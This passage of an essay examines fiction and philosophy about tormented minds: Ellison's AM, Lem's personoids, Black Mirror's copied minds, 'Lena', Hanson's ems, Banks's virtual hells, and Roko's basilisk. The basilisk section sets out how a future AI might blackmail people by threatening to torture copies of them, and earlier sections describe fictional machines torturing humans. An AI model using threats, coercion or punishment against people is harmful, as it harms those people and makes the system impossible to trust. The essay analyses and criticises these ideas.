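Most theodicies deny the fifth claim. They propose that free will makes suffering unavoidable, that suffering strengthens character, that people deserve it, or that God has reasons nobody else can understand. Harris-Fain quotes Mark Twain as saying that anyone who believes in an all-powerful deity and looks at the state of the universe must conclude that God is a "malign thug." This view keeps God's unlimited power but rejects the third claim. AM is not good, all-powerful or all-knowing, so its cruelty presents no such puzzle.

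It is hard to explain why a cruel god would allow anything good. The philosopher Stephen Law discussed this puzzle in 2010 as the "evil-god challenge". Every theodicy, or explanation of why a good god allows evil, can be reversed to explain why an evil god allows good. An evil god might give people health so that they dread losing it, or children so that they can grieve for them. Few people find these explanations convincing, and Law asked why the ordinary theodicies should be any more convincing.

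The mirror-image explanations work rather well in Ellison's story. AM feeds its captives just enough to keep them alive. Harris-Fain suggests that it may have mixed feelings, since it sustains the five and sometimes gives them pleasure. But each of these favours also prolongs the torture or makes it worse, as the hope of canned food does. The free-will defence has a counterpart too, since AM leaves the captives enough freedom to hurt one another. For most of the journey they do, until Ted uses that freedom to kill the others and end their suffering.

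The other change is that AM's victims belong to the species that made it. In Judaism and Christianity people owe their existence to God and are the ones who complain, whereas in Ellison's story AM complains. Ower describes the ordinary relationship as a "circle of love", in which God creates people and they fulfil themselves by loving him in return. People made AM for a war, and AM returns their hatred. Ower calls AM partly a tragic victim.

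AM could therefore demand a theodicy from humanity, but humanity has an excuse that God does not. The builders were neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they made AM conscious by accident. This doesn't clear them entirely, since they did build a machine to kill people, but it makes their offence against AM something like negligence. AM never considers this excuse. It also doesn't claim that the captives' pain will improve them or serve any larger good, so the only justification left is that they deserve it.

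### Can anyone deserve endless punishment?

The usual objection to eternal hell is that no human life contains enough wrongdoing to deserve it. Suppose a person's offences deserve a total amount of punishment D, and each year in hell inflicts an amount p. After D/p years the person has suffered all that they deserve, and any further punishment is excess. A worse sinner has a larger D and takes longer to reach that point, but still reaches it as long as D is finite and p does not shrink toward zero. *Visions of Gehenna* treats Dante's poem as the culmination of a long effort to reconcile eternal damnation with divine justice.

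Defenders of hell have three well-known replies. Some medieval theologians held that an offence against an infinitely great being is infinitely serious, so D has no limit. Others have argued that the damned go on sinning in hell, so the punishment they deserve keeps growing. A more recent view is that hell is not an imposed punishment, because the damned choose to stay away from God and could leave if they wanted to.

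AM can't use any of these defences of eternal punishment. Its greatness is finite and can be measured in miles of printed circuits. Its captives can't repeat the offence of building it, even if they took part the first time, and they aren't free to leave.

AM has a better reply, though. The objection depends on the original harm being finite, but if AM cannot die or escape, the harm done to it may never end. Confining its victims forever would then at least match that harm in length.

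That AM suffers for as long as its captives do doesn't justify what it does to them. On most views, what someone deserves depends on both the harm they caused and how responsible they were for it. If the builders made AM conscious by accident, they deserve much less suffering each year than AM endures, even if their punishment never ends. But AM makes its captives suffer more than it does, because it adds starvation and mutilation to confinement. And if the five captives had no part in building AM, as seems likely, they deserve no punishment at all. In that case, we can condemn AM without the proportionality objection, however strong that objection is against eternal hell.

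### The embarrassed god of "Non Serviam"

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem approached these questions from the maker's point of view. According to Rothfork's *Lem*, his father, a physician, brought him up with a scientific outlook, and Lem once spent many hours over coffee arguing about God with his friend Karol Wojtyła, the future Pope John Paul II. Lem's "Non Serviam" (1971) is written as a review of an imaginary scientific book. The title means "I will not serve", words traditionally attributed to Satan.

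Professor Dobb, who wrote the imaginary book, creates conscious beings called personoids inside a computer. They have no bodies, and their world consists of mathematics. Generations of them live there while Dobb listens without revealing himself. Some begin to debate whether anyone made them and, if so, what they owe him.

One personoid argues that personoids owe their maker no service. An all-powerful creator could have made his existence certain. Their maker either chose not to or could not, so he has no right to punish those who doubt it. A good creator also cannot demand love under threat, because that would be coercion. If he left them in doubt because he lacked the power to remove it, he might deserve pity, but not worship. The personoid concludes that they should treat one another well for their own sake, whether or not a maker is watching.

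Dobb has no answer to this, and he doesn't want one. He admits that he could add an afterlife to the program, then reward the believers and punish the rest. He thinks that punishing them would be a contemptible act of revenge against innocent beings completely in his power. He won't even announce himself, because anything he can imagine them saying to him would embarrass him. But he can only delay the day when his university, which pays for the computer's electricity, makes him switch the machine off and end their world.

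The personoids' argument from doubt would not help AM's captives, who know who torments them. The argument about coerced love doesn't apply either, because AM would get nothing from their love. Refusing to serve defies a god who wants servants, but AM only wants victims, so Ted can defy it only by killing other captives to put them out of its reach.

The makers in Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994) are in an even weaker position than Dobb. *Deus in Machina* (Webb, 1996) describes how the novel's human characters set up an artificial universe in which insect-like creatures evolve. The humans plan to introduce themselves as its creators. Before they can, the creatures work out their own laws of physics and prove to their own satisfaction that nobody outside could have made their world, and the humans have to abandon it.

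### Pain as bait in the Hyperion novels

Unlike AM, the machines in Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990) have a use for their victims' suffering. In Webb's summary, artificial intelligences that once served humanity have broken away and are trying to build a machine god, the Ultimate Intelligence. They discover that humanity has unknowingly given rise to its own god, which has three parts. One part, Empathy, has fled back in time to escape the war between the two gods.

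The machines use the Shrike, a four-armed creature covered in blades, and its Tree of Pain, a structure of steel thorns on which thousands of people hang impaled and cannot die. The tree is supposed to broadcast enough pain to draw Empathy out of hiding. The machines have also prepared a body for Empathy, an artificial copy of the poet John Keats, who turns out not to want the role. Webb calls the tree a deliberate parody of the Crucifixion. It reverses the Gospel story of a god who suffers for human beings by making them suffer so that the machines can catch a god.

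This purpose explains some things that Ellison's story leaves obscure. The machines have to keep their victims alive because dead people would send no signal. They have a reason to keep adding victims until Empathy is caught, and a reason to stop afterward, since the tree would then be useless. The plan works only if their enemy is compassionate, because a god as indifferent as the universe Ellison described would not respond to the signal.

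The novels also avoid the problem of evil by having no single all-powerful ruler. The critic Joseph Francavilla called the ending of Ellison's story Manichean, after an ancient religion in which good and evil are rival powers and neither is supreme. The term fits Simmons's warring gods better than it fits AM, whose only opponents are five captives. In a Manichean universe, suffering exists because the good god hasn't defeated its rival, not because it permits suffering for some hidden reason. In Simmons's version, part of the good god has also fled.

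The people on the tree get no benefit from the machines' purpose, and nobody asked for their consent. Simmons raises the issue through Sol Weintraub, a scholar whose daughter is ageing backwards toward her birth. In his dreams a voice orders him to sacrifice her, as God ordered Abraham to sacrifice Isaac. Weintraub spends years on the biblical story and decides that any loyalty that puts obedience above decency toward an innocent person is evil. He eventually hands his daughter to the Shrike, but only after she asks him to in a dream and he comes to believe that Abraham was testing God.

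## Copied minds used as tools and labour

The machines in Simmons's novels torture people to catch a god, but in stories about copied minds the tormentor is usually a human who wants something more ordinary, such as a well-run house. The victim is an exploited copy, an emulation of a particular person that somebody else owns and can duplicate, speed up, reset and delete. No slave-owner ever had these four powers over a person, and each removes a protection that even badly treated human workers have.

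Skilled workers can bargain because they are hard to replace. The owner of a copied worker can replace her by duplicating a file, and the replacement has the same skills. If she goes on strike, he can start a version saved before she decided to. He can also try a threat on one copy and a lie on another, then apply whichever works to the rest.

A copied mind running fast enough can go through six months of solitary confinement before anyone outside could object. For a human prisoner, those months pass at the same rate as for everyone outside. Someone has to keep feeding the prisoner, and in that time a lawyer may file an appeal or a guard may begin to have doubts.

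Human workers remember how their employers treat them. They get tired, talk to each other and learn which promises are worthless. Resetting a copy to an earlier state erases her fatigue, her grievances and any testimony she could give about what her owner did.

A dismissed worker can sue her employer or go to a newspaper, but a deleted copy can do neither. Deletion is also not a reliable escape for the copy, because an owner with a backup can restore it. AM, by contrast, could not revive the dead, so Ted could free its other captives by killing them.

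A law could restore most of these protections, for instance by treating deletion as killing. In the best-known stories, such a law either doesn't exist or doesn't help the copies.

### Greta's copy and Joe's copy

"White Christmas", which Charlie Brooker wrote for *Black Mirror*, first aired in December 2014. Greta, a wealthy woman, has a company make a copy of her, called a "cookie", to run her house. According to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, the copy counts backwards under anaesthetic, seems to leave her body, and turns out to be on a chip the size of a bean. Matt explains what she is, gives her a virtual body, and puts her in a white room that is empty except for a control panel.

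Greta's copy refuses to work. Greta agreed to the operation and the copy remembers agreeing, but only to having a servant. Matt breaks her resistance by speeding up her experience of time while she is alone, first for what feels like a few weeks (two, according to a review in Reactor) and then for what feels like six months. By the end she is so desperate for something to do that running the house is a relief. The Reactor review calls her position "effectively slavery". She is valuable because she knows exactly how Greta likes her floor heated and her toast cooked, and she knows this only because she has Greta's mind.

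Sci-fi Interfaces' *Mind Crimes* (2017) argues that the customers must understand what they have bought. With thousands of cookies in use, one of them would sooner or later get a message out, perhaps through its choice of songs or in Morse code, and the police officers at the end of the episode plainly know that a cookie can suffer. The scene is good evidence of what the police know, but weaker evidence about householders. They could know that the device contains a copy of a mind and still not believe that the copy feels anything, and having already paid for it gives them a motive to doubt it.

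The second copy in the episode is of Joe, a murder suspect. The copy seems to have shared a snowbound cabin with Matt for five years, but the cabin is inside a cookie. On Christmas Day he finally describes how he killed his former fiancée's father and left behind a small girl, who then froze to death outside. The police will use this confession to convict the original Joe, which makes his right to silence worthless. Before leaving for the holiday, an officer sets the copy's time to run at 1,000 years a minute, with a Wizzard Christmas song playing on repeat.

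At 1,000 years a minute, the copy would live through 1.44 million years in a day. He would live through 300,000 years, about the age of our species, in five hours. A year has roughly 526,000 minutes, so his mind runs about 526 million times faster than the officer's.

No computer is likely to manage this. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate that simulating one mouse neuron takes between 0.3 and 4 million calculations a second. If human neurons needed as many, simulating a brain with 86 billion of them at 526 million times normal speed would take at least 10²⁵ calculations a second, which would require millions of today's fastest supercomputers. The hardware would also have to be very compact, because light travels only about half a millimetre in what the copy experiences as a thousandth of a second. Signals take some tens of milliseconds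 to cross a real brain, so a machine that kept the same timing could be no more than a centimetre or two across.

Much lower speeds would still allow cruelty, as Greta's ordeal needs only a small fraction of Joe's rate. Running a copy faster saves the tormentor time but doesn't reduce the computing required. A thousand years of solitude takes about as many calculations as a thousand years of useful work. An owner who wants labour therefore has a reason to keep punishments short, while one who wants revenge may think long punishments are worth the computing they use.

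### "Lena" and the willing worker

"Lena" (2021), by the British writer who publishes as qntm, is written as a future encyclopedia entry on MMAcevedo, the first brain scan that anyone could run as a working mind, made in 2031 from a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo. The title alludes to a photograph of the model Lena Forsén that engineers took from *Playboy* and used for decades as a standard test image. Acevedo's scan also becomes a standard. He tries and fails to control its use, and comes to regard being scanned as the greatest mistake of his life. By the time of the entry, millions of copies of him are running at any moment.

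Most scanned people in this world wake up confused and then panic, so operators put them through procedures such as "red-washing" and "blue-washing", which the entry never explains. Acevedo doesn't need these procedures because he wakes cheerful and curious, expecting to take part in an exciting experiment. Operators manage him mainly by lying. They tell him it is 2033, because an earlier date makes him suspicious of how good the technology is and a later one makes him ask about everything he has missed. When a job requires him to know the real year, they say the original Acevedo is alive and enjoying his retirement, since news of his death makes the copy withdraw and stop cooperating.

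On menial work, Acevedo's performance drops after 200 to 300 hours of subjective time, and he revolts about 100 hours later. The entry reports this as a manufacturer might report battery life. The operators don't need to settle the revolt, because they can start again from the original file with a cheerful Acevedo who knows nothing about it.

Nobody in "Lena" seems to enjoy hurting anyone. Unlike AM, which never loses interest in its captives, the operators want work done and care about the copy's welfare only when it affects output.

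In *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective* (2023), Mercator says that qntm originally meant to explore dehumanization and automation through the ethics of uploading. About a year after the story, qntm published a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". A reader who cites that post in the Hacker News discussion *Lena by qntm (2021)* goes further and calls the story a parable about slavery and labour rights, in which bland jargon hides torture. The same reader points out that the technology makes little sense, because an operator could run the cooperation procedure once and save the result instead of repeating it every time a copy starts. That is a fair objection to "Lena" as a forecast, but a more efficient industry would hardly be kinder, since it would break one copy and then sell duplicates of it.

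### "USS Callister" and the human sadist

In "USS Callister" (2017), another *Black Mirror* episode, the owner uses his copies for play rather than useful work. Robert Daly, chief technical officer of the company that makes the online space game Infinity, feels that his colleagues don't respect him. At home he keeps a private version of the game, modelled on his favourite old television series, with a crew of copied colleagues who have to flatter him and play along with his adventures. When the newest, Nanette Cole, refuses, he removes her face so that she suffocates without dying. He turns another into a monster. To keep his business partner James Walton obedient, he copied Walton's young son, killed the boy in front of his father, and kept the DNA so that he could do it again.

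Daly makes his copies from DNA, which holds no memories, so in reality he would get at best something like a twin who had never heard of him. An early draft of the script explained the copies' memories with implants that record what people see and hear, but Brooker thought this was too much detail and cut it.

Daly's cruelty is much easier to explain than AM's. Daly is a resentful man who works in the same office as his victims, so he already has the grievance and the close knowledge of them that a machine would have to acquire. The technology only gives him power over them where no one else can see.

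Liptak, in *Trapped in the machine*, compares the two *Callister* episodes with Ellison's story and concludes that people, whether human, digital or mechanical, will do horrific things if nobody can stop them. This is too strong as a generalisation, because Lem's Professor Dobb has complete power over his personoids and finds the thought of punishing them contemptible. Even so, if copying a mind became as easy as it is for Daly, a society in which nearly everyone behaved like Dobb would still contain some people like Daly, and each could own as many victims as his computer could hold.

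The copies escape into the public game at the end of the first episode, and Daly dies. In the sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity" (2025), they are short of the game's currency and rob other players to survive, while the real Walton, who runs the company, wants to hide the illegal copying. At the centre of the game, they discover that Infinity is so good because a copy of Daly is trapped there, exploited as much as Greta's copy is. He tells Nanette that he is a good guy but then, despite being a captive himself, tries to duplicate her against her will for company. Liptak sees the original Daly's sadism in this, though loneliness explains a good deal of it.

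### Robin Hanson's economy of copies

The most detailed attempt to forecast a world of copied workers is a nonfiction book, *The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson. He assumes that brain emulation arrives before any other kind of machine that can do most human jobs, and uses standard economics and social science to work out the consequences. He calls the copies "ems".

Hanson expects copies' wages to fall until they cover little more than hardware, power and cooling. As long as an extra copy produces more in an hour than it costs to run, somebody can profit by making one. Each new copy makes labour less scarce, which lowers the value of an hour's work until it roughly equals the running cost. He expects most copies to descend from fewer than a thousand exceptionally productive people and to work for most of their waking hours. A typical copy would run about a thousand times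 faster than a human being and live through about 2.7 years in a day.

Hanson's scenario resembles "Lena", but he disputes that such lives would be miserable. Poverty would not make an em hungry, cold or ill, because a comfortable virtual room costs little compared with running the mind inside it. Employers would copy people who like to work and do it well, and he thinks such people tend to be fairly content. He adds that most people before the industrial era lived close to subsistence and still found life worth living. Many of his ems are "spurs", copies of a rested worker that do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower speed. Hanson expects them to accept this because ending would seem to them more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying.

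Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university, replied that the owners would have no reason to limit themselves to hard-working volunteers. They would copy the most docile people they could find and keep the copies as slaves. Hanson answered that very docile people are not usually the most productive. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought Hanson's copies were too human. He argued that owners with unlimited duplicates to experiment on would soon learn how to alter minds, and competition would favour any alteration that raised output, whatever it did to the worker.

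Much of this argument depends on whether contented workers produce more than frightened ones, which probably varies with the job. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that slave-owners relied on pain where work needed mainly effort, as in field gangs, and on rewards where it needed care, because a frightened and resentful worker can do careful work badly without anyone noticing. By that reasoning, Matt makes a mistake when he tortures Greta's copy for six months and then gives the copy control of the house where Greta sleeps. The same reasoning would give less protection to copies who only moved boxes.

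"Lena" suggests another difficulty, which is that selecting for good mood can produce pleasant working lives that no worker would agree to if he knew the facts. Acevedo, the most popular worker in the story, is popular because he is cheerful, as Hanson would predict, and his life may well be worth living for the first couple of hundred hours. But unlike Hanson's spurs, who know that they are spurs, he stays cheerful because the operators lie to him and discard him when he finds out.

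Even if Hanson is right about the typical em, his argument has little bearing on the exceptions. In an economy of a trillion copies, if people like Daly owned one in every million, there would be a million victims.

### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and whether anyone has emulated even a worm's depends on how strictly the word is defined. Under the strict definition Zanichelli and colleagues use, an emulation must produce the original's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation only has to match the outputs. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.

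Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a model that combines the two, preferably in a real or simulated body. Zanichelli and colleagues describe progress in these areas up to September 2025.

| Animal | Wiring map | Working models |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged; tracing and checking under way | Particular circuits, such as eye control |
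| Fruit fly | Complete adult maps | Whole-brain models that predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | Proof of concept |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Human-scale test runs with simplified neurons |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. The cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. The images would take up more than two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

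Recording a brain's activity may prove harder than mapping its structure. Researchers can take as long as they need to image a dead brain, but they have to record a living one while it works, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope instead to learn from small animals how a brain's structure determines its activity, and then apply this to larger brains. Nobody knows whether that will work, or which biological details an emulation can safely leave out.

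The mapping method also rules out Greta's arrangement, in which a copy serves the person it was made from. Technicians fix the brain chemically after death and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, so the first human copy made this way would have no living original.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a complete fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons, to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company released the code for its brain model, which drew on work published in 2024. It did not release the code for the new part, which links the brain to the body. Eon said it would emulate a mouse brain within two years.

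A newer map, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, became public in September. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and that software engineers immediately made it run the video game *Doom*. Others had the virtual fly trade cryptocurrency or play the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, and one person on Reddit worried that people were torturing it. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that these virtual brains are not conscious. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he explains that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly, for example, had trained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

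Mineault also notes that the wiring map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not their exact strength or delay, or the electrical properties of each cell. In the 2024 model, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each link by multiplying its number of connections by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Remarkably, the model still reproduces some of a fly's behaviour. But wiring varies little between flies, whereas a copy of a human brain would also need to include whatever a lifetime of learning has changed.

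The experts who contributed to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulation soon and doubted it would ever arrive. They thought that if it did, it would probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), though AI might speed it up.

If they are right about the order, Hanson's main assumption and most of the economic case for copying workers fail. A program that had learned Greta's habits could run her house without containing a copy of her mind, just as a model trained on a diary can imitate its author. Matt would have no reason to break anyone, and Acevedo's operators could use something cheaper that never revolts. Daly would still have a motive, because he wants the particular people who slighted him, and so would the officer who leaves Joe's copy running over Christmas.

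## Virtual hells and resurrection for punishment

A virtual hell is a simulated place built to punish copied or recreated minds. The officer in "White Christmas" makes a private hell for Joe's copy by leaving it running over the holiday. In Iain M. Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), hells are public institutions that governments defend, and a contractor supplies the hardware.

### The hells of *Surface Detail*

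The novel belongs to Banks's series about the Culture, a rich galactic civilisation led by benevolent machines. Many other civilisations can also record a person's mind and run it after the body dies. According to Hibbert's (2012) review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, *Surface Detail*, many of these peoples had a hell in their traditional religion and built a simulated version once they could give the dead an afterlife, and some began sentencing people to it. Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks' Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells* likewise treats the book as a story about technology that makes religious afterlives possible.

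The hell shown in most detail belongs to a species called the Pavuleans. Two Pavulean academics, Prin and Chay, break into it while still alive, hoping to bring back testimony that will turn the public against it. Near the start, they hide by a mill whose wheel turns on bearings of cartilage laced with the nerves of the condemned, so each turn causes someone agony.

Prin escapes but has to leave behind Chay, who becomes convinced that no world outside hell ever existed. This frustrates her tormentors, because a person who expects nothing cannot be disappointed. They give her a lifetime in another simulation to restore her hope, so that she can suffer fully again. Later they make her an angel who may permanently kill one of the damned each day. At that rate, emptying a hell of a million inmates would take more than 2,700 years, even if nobody new arrived. Every inmate would have reason to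 hope to be chosen that day, which may be part of the cruelty.

Joiler Veppers, the richest person in his society, has spent a century collecting contracts to run hells owned by various civilisations, and about 70 per cent of all the hells now operate on his country estate. He has no religious interest in punishment. He is also a rapist and murderer, and one of his victims is Lededje Y'breq, a woman he owns as a slave. A Culture ship had secretly fitted her with a device that records her mind, so she wakes in a new body and sets out to kill him.

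SciFi Bloggers' *Surface Detail* quotes Banks's summary of the dispute over virtual hells, in which "some faiths insisted on them" while other civilisations "objected profoundly to the idea of torture". The two sides agree to settle the matter with a war inside a simulation. After several decades the anti-hell side is losing, so its commanders try to hack the simulation, then take the war into reality, where they can destroy the computers running the hells. Veppers, who wants to escape his contracts because they would be worthless if the hells became illegal, secretly arranges an attack on his own estate.

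### Hell as a deterrent

A Pavulean politician who defends hell says that people "need the threat of punishment in the afterlife" to keep them from behaving like beasts. MostlyFiction (2011) attributes the same reasoning to the whole pro-hell side. This is the oldest practical argument for hell, but it is weaker when people have to build the hell themselves.

Suppose a person is tempted by a crime that would benefit them by g. They believe it has a probability q of sending them to hell, and they expect hell to harm them by L. If they consider nothing else, they will refrain when qL is greater than g. Both q and L describe what the person believes, so torturing actual inmates affects the decision only if it serves as evidence that changes those beliefs. Religions have sustained belief in hell for centuries without verified evidence that anyone is there, and this belief may deter crime. In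 2012 the psychologists Azim Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla compared 67 countries and found that crime was lower where more people believed in hell, though a correlation between countries cannot show that the belief was the cause.

One possible argument for a real hell is that a population with advanced technology would eventually see through a bluff. That argument implies that the Pavulean authorities should publicise their hell, but Hibbert points out that they try to keep its existence from becoming generally known. People can't be deterred by a punishment they haven't heard of, and although rumours might deter them, rumours could spread without any real inmates. If the authorities believed their own argument, they would welcome Prin's testimony because it would publicise the hell. Instead, they offer to release Chay in exchange for his silence, presumably because they expect the public to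 be revolted.

Criminologists, including Daniel Nagin, have generally found that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence, and a virtual hell adds only severity. It can also remove the incentive to stop, since someone who already faces endless torture for one crime risks nothing more by committing a second.

The novel makes few of these points directly. It answers the politician mainly by showing what hell is like, so that he sounds feeble in comparison. *It Doesn't Have To Be Right…* (2010), a review on a science fiction blog, suggests Banks may mean that there is no acceptable argument for hell, which would explain why its defenders offer only lies and evasions. Fantasy Literature's *Surface Detail by Iain M. Banks* finds the treatment shallow and sums it up as "Hell is an awful idea and I hate it."

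Abigail Nussbaum complains in Strange Horizons that Banks never says who goes to hell or for what crimes, and that the only inmates he shows are blameless or pitiable. She adds that he spends much of the book listing the crimes of Veppers, whom no court will ever punish, without considering that some people might be comforted to think of such a man in hell. Nussbaum is right that this leaves the case for retribution unanswered, although the proportionality objection to divine punishment would apply equally to a government running a virtual hell.

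Veppers supports Banks's side of the deterrence argument better than the critics allow. He knows that the hells are real, since they run on his land, but he behaves as he likes because he doesn't expect to end up in one. The characters never settle the argument. The hells on his estate are destroyed because one side broke its word and Veppers wanted to get out of a contract.

### Torture for information in *Altered Carbon*

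In Richard K. Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), nearly everyone has a device at the top of the spine that stores their mind, so a person whose body dies can move to another. Courts punish criminals by storing their minds, sometimes for decades, while other people use their bodies. Prisoners feel nothing while stored, but the penalty is harsh because they may return to find their family old or dead. The state could use the same technology to create a hell, but it mostly uses it to store prisoners.

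Takeshi Kovacs, a former elite soldier working as a private investigator, is wearing the body of a disgraced policeman. Criminals who mistake him for that policeman put him in a simulation and torture him to find out what he knows. They can inflict injuries that would kill a real body, then restore his simulated body and start again, and the simulation runs much faster than ordinary time. He gets out by convincing them that he is someone more dangerous to hold than the policeman.

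Kovacs's torturers would stop if they got what they wanted, but victims in the Pavulean hell can give nothing that would end their torture. An interrogator would also have no reason to restore a victim's hope, as happens to Chay, except as a bribe. Interrogation under torture is worst for a victim who knows nothing, because he has no information to trade and cannot prove that he has none.

Torture is a poor way to learn the truth, since people in enough pain will say anything. An interrogator who questioned two copies of a person separately and believed only what both reported could still be misled, because the copies think alike and might well invent the same lie. The law in Morgan's world forbids anyone to run two copies of a person at once, though his criminals have little respect for the law.

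Most of his characters treat a restored mind as the same person. The wealthy Laurens Bancroft, for example, cannot remember his own death because his last backup was made before it, but he has no doubt that he was the victim and hires Kovacs to investigate.

### The machine that punishes people for not building it

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong forum user called Roko described a future AI that torments people even though it is trying to do good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the forum, had proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and reasoned better, a goal he called "coherent extrapolated volition". Such a machine might prevent most of the roughly 150,000 deaths each day, so every day of delay in building it would be a disaster by its own standards.

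Roko argued that the machine would therefore want people to hurry, and that it might have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw this would give more, and the machine would be built sooner. He thought the people most at risk were those who had considered the argument, since only they could respond to the threat. He admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought a strict utilitarian might approve of it.

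*Roko's basilisk*, an account on the AI safety research discussion site Alignment Forum, explains that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI with this goal. Many retellings instead present his argument as a fund-raising appeal. He also offered worried donors a way to avoid punishment by buying a lottery ticket and promising the winnings to AI research. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money.

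The name "Roko's basilisk" dates from early 2011. A basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, and David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988) had used the word for an image that destroys the minds of people who look at it.

In Roko's wording, the machine threatens the donors themselves, some of whom might live to see it. To punish those who had died, it would have to recreate them, and this has become the usual version of the threat. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) describes an AI that threatens to clone you and torture the clone, and compares the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as believers because what they stand to gain or lose in eternity outweighs anything they give up on earth. The machine in this version uses torture purely as a deterrent, as the Pavulean politician claims to do, and not out of hatred.

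### Whether the copy is you

A threat to punish a copy of you assumes that the copy's pain should concern you now, much as your own future pain does. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, an article hostile to LessWrong, attributes a strong form of this view to Yudkowsky, in which a person is a pattern of information and anything that runs the pattern is that person, not just someone very similar.

The obvious objection to fearing a virtual hell is that you will never feel what your copy feels. In *Surface Detail*, a dying woman called Auppi Unstril takes no comfort in the backup of her mind, because it "wouldn't be her". If all Pavuleans agreed with her, a purely selfish one would have no reason to fear hell, since somebody else would serve the sentence. RationalWiki suggests that your attitude to copies of yourself is partly a choice, and that identifying with them gives anyone who can make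 them a great deal of power over you.

The threat can still work on people who reject the identity claim. Kidnappers threaten parents with a child's pain, and an altruist may want to prevent the torture of a stranger who happens to share his memories. Roko's potential victims were altruists, but such an altruist would have no reason to worry more about his own copy than about anyone else's.

In the usual version of the basilisk, a machine uses records to make a copy of a person after their death. Suppose Anna dies in 2040 and her family cremates her. She leaves emails, photographs, medical files and a few hours of video. A century later, an AI builds a mind consistent with all these records, gives it a body, and punishes it because Anna kept her savings.

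If a person is a living body or brain, the new woman is not Anna, because nothing physical has survived. Derek Parfit instead argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, and that this continuity need not have its normal cause. This is about the most favourable view for the basilisk, but it still requires the copy to have Anna's memories. The records contain only some of them, so the AI would have to make up the rest, like the language model that invents a childhood event missing from a diary.

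The records would have enormous gaps. If they left open only a hundred independent yes-or-no facts about Anna's mind, 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different minds would fit them equally well, and the AI could not tell which was hers. If it built all of them to be sure of including her, nearly every one would be somebody else. RationalWiki similarly objects that the missing data no longer exist and that nobody could reconstruct them without reversing entropy, the tendency of ordered things to become disordered. The view that a person is a pattern doesn't solve this problem, because the AI does not have the pattern.

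A perfect match would raise another difficulty, which the philosopher Bernard Williams described in the 1950s. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. If Charles's brother Robert woke up with the same memories, he would have an equal claim to be Fawkes, but two people cannot both be Fawkes. An AI could make two Annas as easily as one. Parfit would answer that strict identity is not what matters, so Anna might have reason to care about both, but this answer works only if both really have her psychology.

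Banks's hells more plausibly punish the original people, because they hold complete recordings of their inmates' minds. The same would be true of an AI that had scanned Anna's brain before the cremation. An AI with only records of her would be threatening Anna with another woman's pain. Anna would feel none of it, but the other woman would still suffer, remembering that she kept the money and believing she was being punished for it.

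### How a future machine could make a threat

The basilisk also requires that a future threat can influence people in the present. Ordinary threats do this. A father who plans to disinherit his son may change the son's behaviour decades before anyone reads the will. But the father can tell his son about the plan. A machine that does not yet exist cannot communicate its threat, so its victims would have to work it out for themselves.

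Roko thought this was possible because of Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The Alignment Forum gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Standard causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice will cause, recommends defecting, because a player who defects gets more whatever the other does. If the players are exact copies of each other, they will choose alike, so they can only get $10 each or $1 each. Causal decision theory still leads both to defect and get $1. Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" takes such correlations into account, so players who follow it cooperate, even if they live centuries apart, provided that each knows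 how the other reasons.

Roko noticed that the same reasoning might permit blackmail. In the Alignment Forum's version, Alice lives before Bob, who is a program. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she leaves him money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice has read the code, so she knows before Bob exists what he will do, and he can threaten her without sending a message.

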